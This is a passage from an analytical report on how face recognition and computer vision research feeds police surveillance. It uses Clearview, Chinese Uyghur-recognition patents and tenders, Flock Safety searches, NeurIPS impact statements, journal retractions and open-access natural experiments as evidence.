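Clearview then offered free trials to individual officers, who only had to enter an email address. Emails released under public records laws show the software spreading from one part of the New York police to another, then to other agencies and abroad. Nobody checked its accuracy first, and Clearview did not submit its algorithm until years later to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests face recognition software.

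Clearview's marketing sometimes contradicts police statements. BuzzFeed News reported that Clearview had emailed agencies in all 50 states about a terrorism suspect "instantly identified" with its software, but the New York police said the software had played no part in the case. Both had a reason to misstate the software's role, since Clearview wanted customers and the police may not have wanted attention. A police chief in North Carolina told BuzzFeed News that he had tested the software with his own photos and found no matches, which may mean only that his face was not in Clearview's collection.

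Some uses are better documented. The first Department of Homeland Security officer to try Clearview was investigating child abuse images, one of which showed the abuser's face. The software found the man in the background of someone else's Instagram photo, and investigators identified him. The department bought a subscription and later signed a million-dollar contract.

The legal cases concerned the photographs and customers that Clearview had added to the research. Privacy regulators in Europe, Canada and Australia found that Clearview needed people's consent to include them in its database. As of September 2023, Clearview had stopped doing business in Europe but had paid none of the fines, and Europeans' faces were still in the database. In Illinois, which requires consent for the use of face prints, Clearview settled a lawsuit by agreeing not to sell private companies or individuals access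 to the database. None of the measures that Hill describes restricted the open methods, which another company could still use.

### Chinese patents that name an ethnic group

Clearview's software was in use before the public knew it existed. Several Chinese patent filings, by contrast, describe recognising Uyghurs, a capability that the companies deny selling. Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in north-west China whom the Chinese government has subjected to mass detention and intensive surveillance.

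BBC News, in *Huawei patent mentions use of Uighur-spotting tech*, quotes three patent filings. Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences filed the first in July 2018. It describes a way to recognise features of pedestrians whether they are sitting or standing, and its list of features includes "race (Han, Uighur)"; the Han are China's majority. A SenseTime filing gives the example of searching for "a middle-aged Uighur with sunglasses and a beard". A Megvii filing describes how to correct wrongly labelled faces in a database, with "Han, Uighur, non-Han, non-Uighur and unknown" as possible labels.

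In Huawei's filing, ethnicity is one item in a list, and the invention would work the same way without it, which gives some support to Huawei's statement that identifying race was never part of the project. Baidu gave a more general defence of one of its own filings, which mentions ethnicity but not Uyghurs. It said that such details illustrate a technique and do not represent its expected use. Biometric Update's article *Huawei, Megvii, SenseTime patents describing biometric ethnicity detection, tracking revealed* also names two smaller firms, Intellifusion and SensingTech, and reports that all the companies gave similar answers.

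SenseTime's explanation is weaker. A spokeswoman called the references "regrettable" and said the filing came before the company's ethics code, which it began to develop in mid-2019. But the filing dates from July 2019, about when that work began.

The best evidence against these denials is a test report that Huawei had marked confidential but left on its own website. IPVM, a research group that covers the video surveillance industry, published parts of it in *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020). In the report, dated January 2018, Huawei checked whether Megvii's face recognition software ran properly on its own cameras and servers. The "basic functions" that Megvii's software passed included a "Uyghur alert".

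Huawei deleted the report after IPVM asked about it, but did not dispute that it was real. The company said the report was "simply a test" with no real-world application. Megvii told the BBC that it "has not developed and will not develop or sell" ethnic labelling. That is hard to reconcile with a test its software passed about 17 months before the patent filing.

| Company | Patent | Company's account | Other evidence |
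|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | pedestrian features, including "race (Han, Uighur)" | race was never part of the project; will ask to delete the reference | tested a "Uyghur alert" six months before the filing |
| SenseTime | search for a Uyghur with a given appearance | regrettable; came before its ethics code | the *New York Times* named it in 2019 among firms that had developed such software |
| Megvii | faces labelled as Han or Uyghur | never developed ethnic labelling; will withdraw the filing | its software passed the "Uyghur alert" test |
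| Flock Safety | search of video by type of "object" | its plate readers do not recognise faces or identify people | police searched for people by appearance |

Megvii's patent was a better guide to what the company could do than its public statements were. But the test report doesn't show that a police force bought the alert.

In Megvii's case, the public record comes close to showing a complete route from research to police use. Megvii's researchers published papers that used the images of Duke students and of customers in the San Francisco café. Its software passed a test for recognising Uyghurs, and Chinese police forces have asked suppliers for that function. But nobody has shown that the tested software used anything learned from the Duke or café images, or that Megvii won any of the police contracts. The parts of the test report that IPVM published identify the model of NVIDIA chip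 in the system, but not the research behind the software.

### An American patent that mentions only objects

The American company Flock Safety is best known for roadside cameras that read number plates. Its patent *System and method for object based query of video content* (2020) covers searching footage from many unrelated cameras by what the footage shows, instead of only by time and place. The system divides the footage into objects and stores each one's class, characteristics, and a confidence score. It also computes a "fingerprint" for each object and compares it with fingerprints from other frames and cameras. If the object is a person, this comparison amounts to person re-identification.

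The abstract mentions only objects, not people or vehicles. The word list that Kalluri and colleagues used would still have flagged the patent because its title contains "surveillance".

Flock's statements about its products are narrower than they may sound. BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* quotes the company as saying that its plate-reading system "does not recognize faces or identify people". Flock also advertises that customers can search footage with phrases such as "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat". Both statements can be true, because finding a man by his clothes does not require his name or a measurement of his face, and a police officer who finds the right footage may not need either.

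In July 2026, 404 Media used search data to show, in *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*, that police had used this feature, called FreeForm, to look for people at least hundreds of times. One search was for a "person on skateboard". Some searches covered many hundreds of cameras, and some mentioned the person's race. Jalopnik reports in *Surprise, Surprise* that Flock denies anyone can search by race or ethnicity, although officers can type descriptions such as a black or white person with certain hair or clothing.

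The search data show what officers typed, but not how the software handled it. A search for "white man in red cap" might return men of every race in red caps if the software ignored the word "white". Running a few hundred such searches on footage with known contents would show whether the software responds to race.

The patent, published in October 2020, was an early sign that Flock was interested in more than number plates, but it did not show how the police would use the product. In August 2026, Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people* cited a WIRED report that the company was developing software to search for drivers by their patterns of movement, using cameras in 6,000 communities.

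### Tenders, tests and search logs

A government agency buying a system often has to publish a tender that lists what the system must do. In late 2019 IPVM found 12 Chinese tenders and project documents, dated from January 2018 to October 2019, that required systems to recognize Uyghurs. All 12 projects are outside Xinjiang, in places as far apart as Gansu and Fujian. Most of the buyers were police, but one was a court in Guangxi.

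The tenders are better evidence than patents of demand for the technology in surveillance, because police forces asked for it and set aside money. But they do not name the suppliers or show that the systems were delivered. The count doesn't really establish the clear nationwide trend that IPVM describes. Seven tenders are from the first ten months of 2019 and five are from 2018, but the 2018 number may be too low because agencies remove old documents from the web. IPVM does not give the total number of video surveillance tenders in the period, so the share that required Uyghur recognition is unknown.

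A system can also meet a tender's requirements but work badly. A draft government guideline from 2017 specified only 70% accuracy in recognising Uyghurs. Suppose this means that the software correctly classifies 70% of Uyghurs and 70% of everyone else, and that one passer-by in a thousand is Uyghur (an invented figure). Among 100,000 people, it would flag 70 of the 100 Uyghurs and 29,970 others, so only about one alarm in 430 would be correct. A police force might still install such a system, and the people it stopped would suffer from the mistakes.

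Contracts provide firmer evidence because they name the seller. IPVM reported that the Chinese authorities had signed a $6 million contract with Hikvision, a large camera maker, that specified Uyghur recognition. By then, Hikvision had been assuring people for years that it no longer sold the function. IPVM had earlier found that Hikvision marketed a camera with Uyghur recognition, but it found no other models from Chinese manufacturers that were openly advertised as having it, so a survey of product brochures would have missed most of the market.

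Procurement records can omit free trials, because an officer who signs up for one does not generate a tender, a contract or an invoice. Anyone who had searched for Clearview only in spending records in 2019 would have missed much of its use by the police. Officers' emails revealed this use, but they became public only because journalists and others asked for them.

NIST's accuracy tests measure how well an algorithm matches faces, so they can show whether the method works independently of a company's scraped photographs. They don't show who bought the software, and a company can sell it for years before submitting the algorithm to NIST, as Clearview did.

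Search logs come closest to recording actual use. Flock's software prompts officers to give a reason or case number for each number plate search, and EFF obtained these entries for June 2024 to October 2025. More than 80 agencies had entered terms such as "roma" or an ethnic slur for Romani people in hundreds of searches, often without mentioning a suspected crime. Patents and contracts would not have revealed these searches. However, officers choose what to write in the log, and those with something to hide can enter a plausible reason.

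Unannounced audits could catch some false declarations about how surveillance cameras are used. In *Who watches the AI watching your street?*, Zorz (2026) describes a design by Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan. Before a city's camera system releases any result, the operator must declare which cameras it used, for what period and for what purpose. An independent body checks the declaration against the rules and stores its decision in a record that is hard to alter. The body can't see the footage, so an operator could claim to be looking for a missing child while following somebody else. Auditors would therefore compare some declarations with what the system released.

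Fujii's condition for deterrence is that the expected penalty should exceed the benefit of misuse:

- chance of being caught × penalty > benefit of misuse

If misuse were worth $1,000 to an operator and the penalty were $50,000, the audits would have to catch more than 2% of cases to deter it. They would miss every case in which an operator bypasses the system, because those leave no entry. The declarations that Zorz describes also do not name the software that analysed the footage. If they included the model and its version, researchers might be able to connect a use of the cameras to a published method, which they cannot do with any of the other records.

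### Papers written with state laboratories

Co-authorship is much easier to count than sales, because papers list their authors' employers. In December 2025 the consultancy Strategy Risks and the Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, published a count of papers from two Chinese state-backed laboratories, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI). The foundation's press release, *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025), reports that the laboratories had written roughly 3,000 papers with overseas researchers since 2020. NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* (2025) gives the laboratories' total as 11,000 papers up to August 2025, so about 27% had an overseas co-author.

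That share is unremarkable, since 21% of China's surveillance papers from 2015 to 2019 had foreign co-authors in the CSET count. The two figures cover different years and subjects, but they suggest that these laboratories work with foreigners only a little more often than Chinese vision researchers in general. "Overseas" also includes every country outside China, and neither account gives the number of the 3,000 papers that had Western co-authors.

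The laboratories have links to surveillance. Lu Jun, SAIRI's director since 2020, is a senior scientist from the state company that built a policing system used for mass detention in Xinjiang. SAIRI also works with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. But the count includes all the laboratories' papers with overseas co-authors, whatever their subject.

The Human Rights Foundation describes AlphaTracker, one of the report's own examples, as capable of "continuous monitoring of individuals in crowded or obscured settings". According to NTD, it is a tool for analysing animal behaviour that can also track objects and recognise identities. The method might be useful for following people, as a general object detector might be, but "individuals" is a misleading word for laboratory animals. Other examples are closer to surveillance. The University of Bath listed Zhejiang Lab as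 a partner in a $13 million programme that included research on recognising people by their walk, a technique Chinese authorities use when they can't see a face.

The press release also states that American funding "reached" Chinese surveillance partners. Its evidence is that SAIRI's papers acknowledge the National Science Foundation 13 times, the National Institutes of Health three times and the Office of Naval Research once. The report explains that Chinese laboratories rarely receive such grants directly, and benefit instead through shared authorship and knowledge. An acknowledgement therefore shows that public money supported someone's work on the paper, but not that any of that money went to China.

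Other studies count fewer papers but choose them more carefully. In *AI Entanglements*, Arcesati, Chang and colleagues (2023) looked for European-Chinese papers with both a relevant keyword, such as "biometrics" or "emotion recognition", and a Chinese co-author from a police or security body or an institution with close ties to one. This excludes most unrelated research, but it would also miss a paper that presents a general tracking method without mentioning people. The US House Select Committee on the CCP draws attention to partners on official US restricted lists. It found that researchers with Pentagon funding may in many cases still work with them. These lists are public, so anyone can check whether a partner was on one when the paper appeared.

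Even a carefully chosen joint paper shows only that researchers in both places worked together. The published method would have been available to the Chinese laboratory anyway, as it was to Ton-That, but the collaboration may have given the laboratory things the paper leaves out, such as practical advice, unpublished code or trained students. Strategy Risks accepts part of this point, and attributes the risk to the laboratories' ties to the state rather than the projects' stated aims.

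A stronger study would check how often methods from the joint papers later turn up in the laboratories' patents or in police contracts, and compare this with methods from papers on similar subjects that the laboratories wrote without foreign partners. If both kinds of method reached the police equally often, the collaboration would probably have made little difference to what the police could buy.

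## Conference impact statements and journal retractions

Conferences and journals decide what to publish and on what conditions, and two efforts have used that power to address surveillance and other harms. In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference, began requiring authors to discuss how their work might affect society. Since 2019 Yves Moreau, an engineering professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, and other academics have pressed journals to retract studies of Uyghurs and other minorities in China.

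Rules like these might change which topics researchers choose, how they describe their work, which data they use, or what other people later build. Most of the evidence is about wording, which is the easiest of these to study.

### From a statement to a checklist

In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a "broader impact" statement covering both good and bad outcomes. The conference told authors that it would not reject a paper solely because of this statement, but that it might reject papers on ethical grounds. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that this left authors unsure what the statement was for.

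In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist question about social impact. In the NeurIPS (2026) paper template, the question is whether the paper discusses both positive and negative impacts. Authors answer yes, no or N/A and justify the answer in a sentence or two. The guidance lists surveillance, disinformation and fake profiles as examples of harmful uses. NeurIPS rejects papers that lack the checklist, but generally doesn't reject a paper for a "no" or "N/A" answer.

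The guidance also says that many papers will be "foundational research and not tied to particular applications". Authors need to mention a harmful application only if there is a direct path to it. For example, they might note that a better image generator could produce deepfakes, but they do not need to say the same of a generic method for training neural networks faster.

This exemption spares authors a lot of speculation, but it also covers much of the research that surveillance depends on. Under the current wording, researchers who develop general training techniques would have little to disclose, even if person re-identification came to rely heavily on those techniques. CSET's count of surveillance tasks also misses this kind of research.

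Other conferences have copied the checklist. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main language processing conferences, says its version is largely based on the one NeurIPS introduced in 2021. But NeurIPS rules apply only to NeurIPS authors. CVPR, the conference whose papers Kalluri and colleagues traced into patents, sets its own rules. Only 96 of the 1,898 papers at NeurIPS in 2020 were mainly about computer vision.

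### What authors wrote in 2020

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers. They averaged 169 words. The shortest read "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words.

To count how many papers had opted out, Ashurst and colleagues read the 361 statements of 60 words or fewer and assumed that anything longer was a real attempt. They classed 185 papers (10%) as opting out, including 25% of theory papers and 2% of applied ones. NeurIPS had said that very theoretical papers could opt out, so it is mildly encouraging that three-quarters of theory papers did not.

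Computer vision researchers wrote impact statements averaging 166 words, the shortest average among applied subfields with at least ten papers. Statements in language processing averaged 340 words, or 223 without the GPT-3 paper, and those in health averaged 265. Length is a poor measure of thought, but computer vision has the best-documented links to surveillance of any field, so one might have expected its researchers to have more to discuss than most.

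The word "surveillance" appears 79 times in the collection, so at most 4% of the statements use it. "Medical" appears 238 times and "privacy" 403 times.

Nanayakkara and colleagues closely read a random sample of the statements and grouped the effects that authors mentioned into themes. They stopped after 300 statements, when further reading added little. A statement could fall under several themes.

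| Theme | Statements (of 300) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 90 | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 72 | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 64 | 21% |
| Privacy, including surveillance | 58 | 19% |
| Environment | 30 | 10% |
| Jobs and working life | 19 | 6% |
| Media and misinformation | 18 | 6% |

The privacy theme includes benefits as well as harms. Some authors wrote that their method would keep personal data on people's own devices, while others worried that theirs would help identify individuals. The published figures do not separate the two, so at most 19% of the statements in the sample warned of surveillance or any other threat to privacy.

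If the sample is typical, about 370 of the 1,898 statements discussed privacy, and no more than 79 used the word "surveillance". Some authors described surveillance in other terms, such as targeting users by their "activity patterns". Even so, authors seem to have found it much easier to write about privacy in general than about people being watched.

### Better wording or a useful record?

A disclosure rule may teach researchers to write acceptable paragraphs and change nothing else. Kalluri and colleagues' complaint about calling people "objects" shows how much wording can hide. Many of the 2020 statements support this concern. Some researchers copied the conference's own sample sentence, that the work "does not present any foreseeable societal consequence", without giving a reason. Others described only benefits, or added a brief warning at the end. One team wrote that any reinforcement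 learning method might have military uses and that their work was "no exception".

Ashurst and colleagues also found an average of 4.6 synonyms for "positive" and 3.6 for "negative" per statement. They call this count a crude proxy, because an author can describe a benefit without using any such word. The gap is also fairly small, and 80% of the statements contained at least one synonym for "negative".

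The time authors spent on impact statements is stronger evidence. In a survey of 50 researchers by Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault, most of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS that year, the great majority spent less than two hours on the statement and nearly half spent less than one. Nanayakkara and colleagues report that respondents regarded the statement with "nonchalance" and saw it as a burden. An hour's writing at the end of a project can't change that project's topic. It might influence the next one, but reading statements from a single year couldn't reveal that.

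The usual reply to this worry is that even a weak statement leaves a record and gives reviewers something to question, and some evidence supports this. One team wrote that its techniques could worsen "heavy surveillance" by making neural network devices cheaper. The current guidance would probably excuse authors from mentioning such an indirect effect, so the 2020 rule led to a disclosure that the present one might not. The GPT-3 team included people whose main contribution was to analyse risks, and 16% of survey respondents had asked someone outside their team for help.

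The record has become harder to use since 2021. Authors may now discuss social impact anywhere in a paper, and the discussion counts towards the page limit, so it takes space from the technical content. NeurIPS publishes the checklist with each accepted paper, so anyone can count the answers, but a "yes" with a section number is much less informative than a paragraph about social impact.

Reviewers can use a disclosure only if the conference gives them grounds to act on it. Under the surveillance section of the code of ethics in the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, researchers should check local laws before they collect or analyse bulk surveillance data, and surveillance should not be used to predict race, gender, sexuality or other protected characteristics. Checking local laws is little help in a country that permits the surveillance. The clause on predicting race is much more useful, because a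 reviewer could cite it against a system for finding Uyghurs in a crowd even if everyone in the training pictures had consented.

NeurIPS enforces its ethics rules cautiously. Reviewers can flag a paper for possible violations, and an ethics committee then comments on it. The committee cannot reject the paper, but the program chairs can in extreme cases. NeurIPS can also revoke publication later. It does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, but it has no equivalent ban on research whose main goal is surveillance.

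The code's rule on datasets is easier to apply than its rule on surveillance. Authors should not use a dataset that its creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise it. NeurIPS keeps a list of such datasets, so a reviewer only has to check the paper's datasets against it. If every vision conference had enforced such a rule in 2020, the many papers that used the Duke images after their withdrawal would have needed a justification. The rule also gives researchers a practical reason to choose other data, which a paragraph about social impact rarely does.

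A question about safeguards has the best chance of affecting later use. Authors who release a risky model or dataset are asked how they will control access, for example by making users agree to conditions. Unlike an impact statement, such conditions affect what other people can download, but they may not work for long. Copies of MS-Celeb-1M spread even though Microsoft's licence banned sharing.

Neither Ashurst and colleagues nor Nanayakkara and colleagues measured whether the requirement changed what anyone later built. They studied the text of accepted papers, so they could not see projects that researchers had dropped or never started. A study of later use could compare how often patents cite NeurIPS papers from before and after 2020 with how often they cite papers on similar subjects from a conference without the requirement. Patents are slow to cite new papers, so changes in what authors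 release would show up sooner. If fewer NeurIPS authors posted unrestricted face recognition models after 2020, with no similar drop among authors elsewhere, that would be early evidence of an effect.

### A study of 300 students' faces

The best-known dispute over a paper on minority faces concerns "Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition", which a Wiley journal put online in August 2018. According to IPVM's *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards*, the researchers photographed 300 students at Dalian Minzu University in north-east China, 100 each of Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean ethnicity. They looked for the part of the face that best predicted a student's ethnicity. An area containing the eyes, nose and mouth gave the highest accuracy, 78%, compared with 33% for guessing. The photographs were posed and well lit, so accuracy on street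 footage would probably be much lower.

The paper attracted wide attention in May 2019, after the graduate student Os Keyes posted about it on Twitter. Moreau asked Wiley to retract it. That November, Wiley replied that the article was "about a specific technology, not any application of that technology", and that face recognition research benefits from including people who are not white.

The second argument does not fit the Dalian paper. Face recognition trained mostly on white people makes more mistakes with everyone else, and more varied pictures can help to correct this. But the Dalian researchers wanted to tell ethnic groups apart, and they reported that the facial areas they had found were "not suitable for general face recognition", so their results would do little to help phones recognize Uyghur students who want to unlock them.

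The first argument, that the paper was about technology and not its applications, is also doubtful. Kirsty Needham of Reuters quotes the study's statement that face recognition has "great application potential in border control, customs check, and public security". IPVM found only a vague suggestion that the results might help anthropologists. The remark about border control refers to face recognition in general, so the researchers did not say outright that they wanted the police to recognise Uyghurs. However, they presented security as a reason to value the field at a time when Chinese police forces were asking suppliers for software that could recognise Uyghurs.

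Curtin University in Australia, where co-author Wanquan Liu had worked for two decades, investigated the study. In August 2021 it found that Liu had neither obtained the students' informed consent nor sought the required ethics approval, and it asked Wiley to retract the paper. The consent form the authors had given Wiley was unsigned and undated, and it omitted the fact that the research was about recognising the students' ethnicity. An approval letter from the Dalian university was dated two months after the authors had submitted the paper.

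Wiley has been slow to act on these findings. It published an expression of concern, a formal warning to readers, in September 2020, and said a year later that it was reconsidering a retraction. In March 2024 it issued *Correction to “Expression of Concern”* (2024), which left the paper in place. The notice is about when the researchers took the photographs, and does not mention consent or ethnic profiling. The researchers had told the journal they took them in 2014, but pictures that seem to come from the same collection appear in a 2010 paper and a 2012 thesis. The date matters because consent given in 2014 would not show that students photographed years earlier had agreed.

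The IEEE, an engineering society that publishes many computing journals, did retract a separate study based on the same collection. According to IPVM, the IEEE's stated reasons were that the face database had been deleted and that the authors did not answer when asked about consent.

### Many more retractions for DNA than for faces

Most of the papers that Moreau has challenged are about DNA. They are relevant to surveillance because police can use genetic databases to identify people, and because some of the researchers were trying to predict faces from DNA. The South China Morning Post's *China’s genetic profiling research faces pushback from academic journals over ethics concerns* puts the number of papers in question at more than 80.

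In August 2020, Retraction Watch (2020) reported an early retraction of a study of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other minorities in Xinjiang. Its corresponding author admitted that the team had no approval from its ethics committee, contrary to the paper's ethics statement. A year later, For Better Science's *Chinese genetics of Uyghur face prediction* (2021) counted four retracted papers by Caixia Li and colleagues, whose work aimed to predict Uyghurs' faces from their genes. Futurism reports that scientists in this line of research collected blood from Uyghurs under the guise of medical check-ups. In December 2021, the journal *Human Genetics* retracted a study of nearly 38,000 men over doubts about consent, according to The Intercept (2021).

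The largest group of retractions came in February 2024, when the journal *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* retracted 18 articles. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, notes that members of the state security services were among the suspect papers' co-authors. The journal gave a narrower explanation for at least one paper, on Tibetans. *Retraction* (2024) states that the consent documents were inconsistent with the research and not detailed enough to settle the concerns.

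Three later notices give similar reasons:

- *Frontiers in Genetics* reports in *Retraction* (2024) that the ethics committee named in a paper on Xinjiang could not confirm having approved it.
- *Scientific Reports* retracted another Xinjiang study because a police officer may have been present when the team took blood. Zhan, Adnan and colleagues (2024), in *Retraction Note*, record that two of the authors disagreed.
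- *Forensic Sciences Research* could not establish whether a Danish study of Uyghur DNA had needed ethical approval, and withdrew it for that reason in *Retraction of: Sequencing of Human Identification Markers in an Uyghur Population* (2025).

Together these accounts describe at least 27 retracted DNA papers, compared with one retracted paper based on photographs of faces. The 27 and the 80 come from different lists, so their ratio is not a success rate.

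The contrast between DNA and faces is sharpest at Wiley. In February 2024, its journal *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* retracted the Tibetan paper because of inadequate consent documents. A month later, another Wiley journal kept the face paper, whose consent form had at least as many faults. The two journals have different editors, which may explain the different decisions. Medical journals also have long experience of checking consent for blood samples, whereas computer scientists have often treated photographs as something anyone may use.

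### Consent or purpose

In nearly all of these cases the editors acted because of concerns about consent or ethics approval, which they can check by asking for documents. A paper's purpose is harder to judge. A method for recognising ethnicity could help to find Uyghurs in a crowd, but it could also help to test whether a face recognition system works equally well for them.

Moreau would go further than most editors. In the interview with IPVM, he asked whether "we really need" models that track vulnerable groups such as Tibetans and Uyghurs, and said publishers "should block certain types of research from China". He described researchers who work on surveillance technology as "playing with fire in an arsenal". The scholars in Times Higher Education's *Publishers urged to take stronger stance on Uighur persecution* (2020) likewise argue that ensuring consent is not enough. By contrast, one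 publisher told the South China Morning Post that it saw no merit in boycotting a whole country's research and would judge each paper by its ethical standards.

The critics are right that the argument cannot rest on consent alone. If the Dalian team had obtained 300 signed consent forms, the method would have been just as useful to the police. The harm would fall on Uyghurs whom the cameras picked out later, none of whom would have signed anything. Students at a state university may also find it hard to refuse, as may a villager who gives blood with a police officer in the room. But a rule about the purpose of research does not require a rule about the nationality of researchers. The NeurIPS clause on predicting race applies equally to laboratories in Dalian and Boston.

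Many researchers share the critics' doubts. In 2020 the journal *Nature* surveyed 480 people who worked on face recognition, computer vision and artificial intelligence. Biometric Update's *Ban public real-time face biometrics, 4 in 10 researchers say* reports that 71% thought research on vulnerable groups was or might be unethical even with consent, while about a quarter thought consent made it acceptable. Opinion was more divided on other points:

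- About 15% said nobody should do research that recognises sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity or sexuality, and over 40% said it should require informed consent.
- 193 of the 480, or 40%, wanted specific consent from the people pictured in face datasets. Others thought that following the images' licence terms was enough.
- A slight majority favoured ethical peer review as a way to prevent abuses, and over 40% favoured more care by journals, including retractions.
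- Just under half wanted ethics boards to approve face recognition studies, though far fewer trusted the boards to do it well.

Two-thirds of the respondents came from Europe and North America. Since China publishes the most papers on surveillance tasks, the survey probably underrepresents the researchers whom these rules would affect most. It also records opinions, and a researcher who disapproves of a study may still cite it or use its data.

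### What a retraction can change

A retraction marks a paper as unreliable or improper, but anyone who has read it still knows the method. The Dalian study appeared online seven months after Huawei's report on Megvii's "Uyghur alert", so retracting it in 2019 would not have taken the alert away from either company. Earlier work by the same researchers might have contributed to such systems, since their pictures seem to go back to 2010, but there is no public evidence that it did.

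*Forensic Sciences Research* removed the supplementary files of the Uyghur study, and *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* withdrew the data behind the Tibetan one. New users will find these data harder to obtain, though existing copies remain. Deleting the Dalian face database may have had the same effect, but it also removed evidence that could have shown whose faces the researchers had photographed, and when.

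The campaign might also discourage researchers from starting such projects. Curtin's findings are a warning to anyone at a Western university thinking of joining one informally, as Curtin says Liu did. They are less of a deterrent in China. Liu left Curtin in 2021 for a professorship at Sun Yat-sen University, which regularly ranks among the country's top ten.

None of these accounts measures whether the retractions reduced research on recognising minorities or its use by the police. Counting English-language papers on ethnicity recognition before and after 2019 would be a start, but a fall might just mean that researchers had switched to Chinese-language journals, where China's security forces already publish most of their work. The count would have to cover both languages, as well as patents and police tenders, to show whether the research had stopped or moved.

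## What happens to inventions when publication is opened or restricted

Researchers cannot tell from a patent's citation of a computer vision paper what the inventor would have done if the paper had been behind a paywall or never published. To find out, they would need to compare two similar groups of papers or inventions, one public and one not. Nobody has run such an experiment in computer vision, but two American policies created similar conditions in other fields. A 2008 rule made medical papers free to read, and secrecy orders hid more than 11,000 inventions during the Second World War. Economists call such events natural experiments because researchers did not choose which papers or inventions were public.

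### Free medical papers

Since April 2008, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, has required the researchers it funds to put their papers in PubMed Central, a free online archive. Journals could hold back the free copy for up to 12 months. *The Impact of Open Access Mandates on Invention* (Bryan and Ozcan, 2021) found that the rule raised the share of funded articles that anyone could read for free by 50 percentage points.

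They then counted how often patents cite these papers in the body text, which Cao and colleagues consider the better sign of real use. After 2008, patents cited NIH-funded papers 12% to 27% more often. Only about half of the papers went from closed to free because of the rule, so the effect on those papers would be about twice as large (24% to 54%) if free access were the only cause.

Estimates like this rely on a method called difference-in-differences. Comparing funded papers before and after 2008 is not enough, because patents might have cited all medical papers more often by then. Comparing funded with unfunded papers after 2008 is not enough either, because the NIH may fund research that is more useful to inventors. Difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons. In this example, the invented figures are patent citations per 1,000 papers:

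| Papers | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded by the NIH | 100 | 140 | +40 |
| Not funded by the NIH | 80 | 100 | +20 |

- Effect of the rule = 40 − 20 = 20 citations

If both groups would have gained the same number of citations without the rule, citations to the funded papers would have risen from 100 to 120, so the rule increased them by about 17%. If both groups would have grown by the same percentage, the funded papers would have reached 125 citations, and the effect would be only 12%. The proposed comparison of the Duke pedestrian images with Market-1501, a benchmark that nobody withdrew, works the same way.

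The main threat to the method is that another change could have affected only the funded papers. The economic stimulus of 2009, for example, gave the NIH about $10 billion, which could have changed the kind of research it paid for. Bryan and Ozcan answer this well by pointing to funded papers in journals that the rule did not affect. Patents did not cite those papers more often. If the research itself had become more useful to inventors, those citations should have risen too.

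Inventors may also have swapped one paper for another, which is harder to rule out. If an inventor cites a free paper instead of a paywalled one with the same information, the citation count for NIH papers rises but the invention stays the same. Bryan and Ozcan found no change in citations to unfunded papers, but a small loss spread over so many papers would be difficult to detect.

Staudt (2020), in *The Impacts of Open Access on Scientists, Inventors, and the Public*, examined the same NIH rule using up to 958,597 articles. A 2016 draft of Bryan and Ozcan's study had covered 13 leading journals. When a typical article became free, its patent citations over the next six to twelve months were 2% to 10% higher than those of similar articles that stayed out of the archive. For articles that became free only because of the rule, the increase was between 37% and 188%. Staudt suggests that journals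 had kept their most valuable articles behind paywalls until the NIH required free access.

The range is wide partly because patents rarely cite an article so soon. The average was 0.013 citations in six months, or one for every 77 articles. Staudt also tried to follow articles over time, but archived articles were already following a different trend from the others, so simple difference-in-differences would have been misleading. The published estimates instead adjust for each article's earlier citations. Even if these estimates are right, an increase within a year might mean only that inventors found the articles sooner, not that they used more of them in the long run.

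*The Impact of Open Access Mandates on Scientific Research and Technological Development* (Probst, Lohmann and colleagues, 2023) found an effect within this range for a later rule. From 2014, the US Department of Energy required its 17 national laboratories to make their papers free. Patents used the affected papers 42% more, and small firms benefited most, but other researchers did not cite the papers more often. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that free access increases industrial use of research, although the size of the effect is uncertain. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The NIH Steps on the Open Access Accelerator* (2025) reports that an NIH policy in effect since 1 July 2025 ended the 12-month delay for newly accepted papers.

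### Wartime secrecy orders

A secrecy order restricts access more than a paywall does, because almost no one can see the invention, even by paying. In July 1940, Congress allowed the US patent office to issue such orders for applications whose publication might harm public safety or defence. The office stopped examining an application once it issued an order, so the inventor received no patent, and from 1941 anyone who disclosed the invention risked two years in prison. About one application in 25 received an order during the war. The office lifted nearly all the orders at once in November 1945.

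Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used archives to identify 6,353 secret applications that later became patents. These patents eventually received more than 1.5 times as many citations as open patents of the same year and technical class. This is more likely because officials had chosen the more important inventions than because secrecy helped the inventions.

Gross therefore compared inventions kept secret for a long time with those kept secret only briefly. An application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one from 1945 for only a few months. The comparison group was open patents from the same class and year, including some that officials had formally reviewed but decided not to keep secret. Gross measured whether any later patent, up to 1979, cited the invention.

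Among patents whose owners had no wartime research contract with the government, secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely to be cited than reviewed patents that stayed open, while secret patents from 1945 were 6.4 points more likely to be cited.

- Effect of longer secrecy = −6.5 − 6.4 = −12.9 percentage points

The margin of error is about 9 points. A loss of 12.9 points is substantial, since 86% of all patents in this group received at least one citation. The shortfall came mostly from patents filed three or four years after the secret invention, and it faded later. Other inventors built on the hidden inventions less, but only for a few years.

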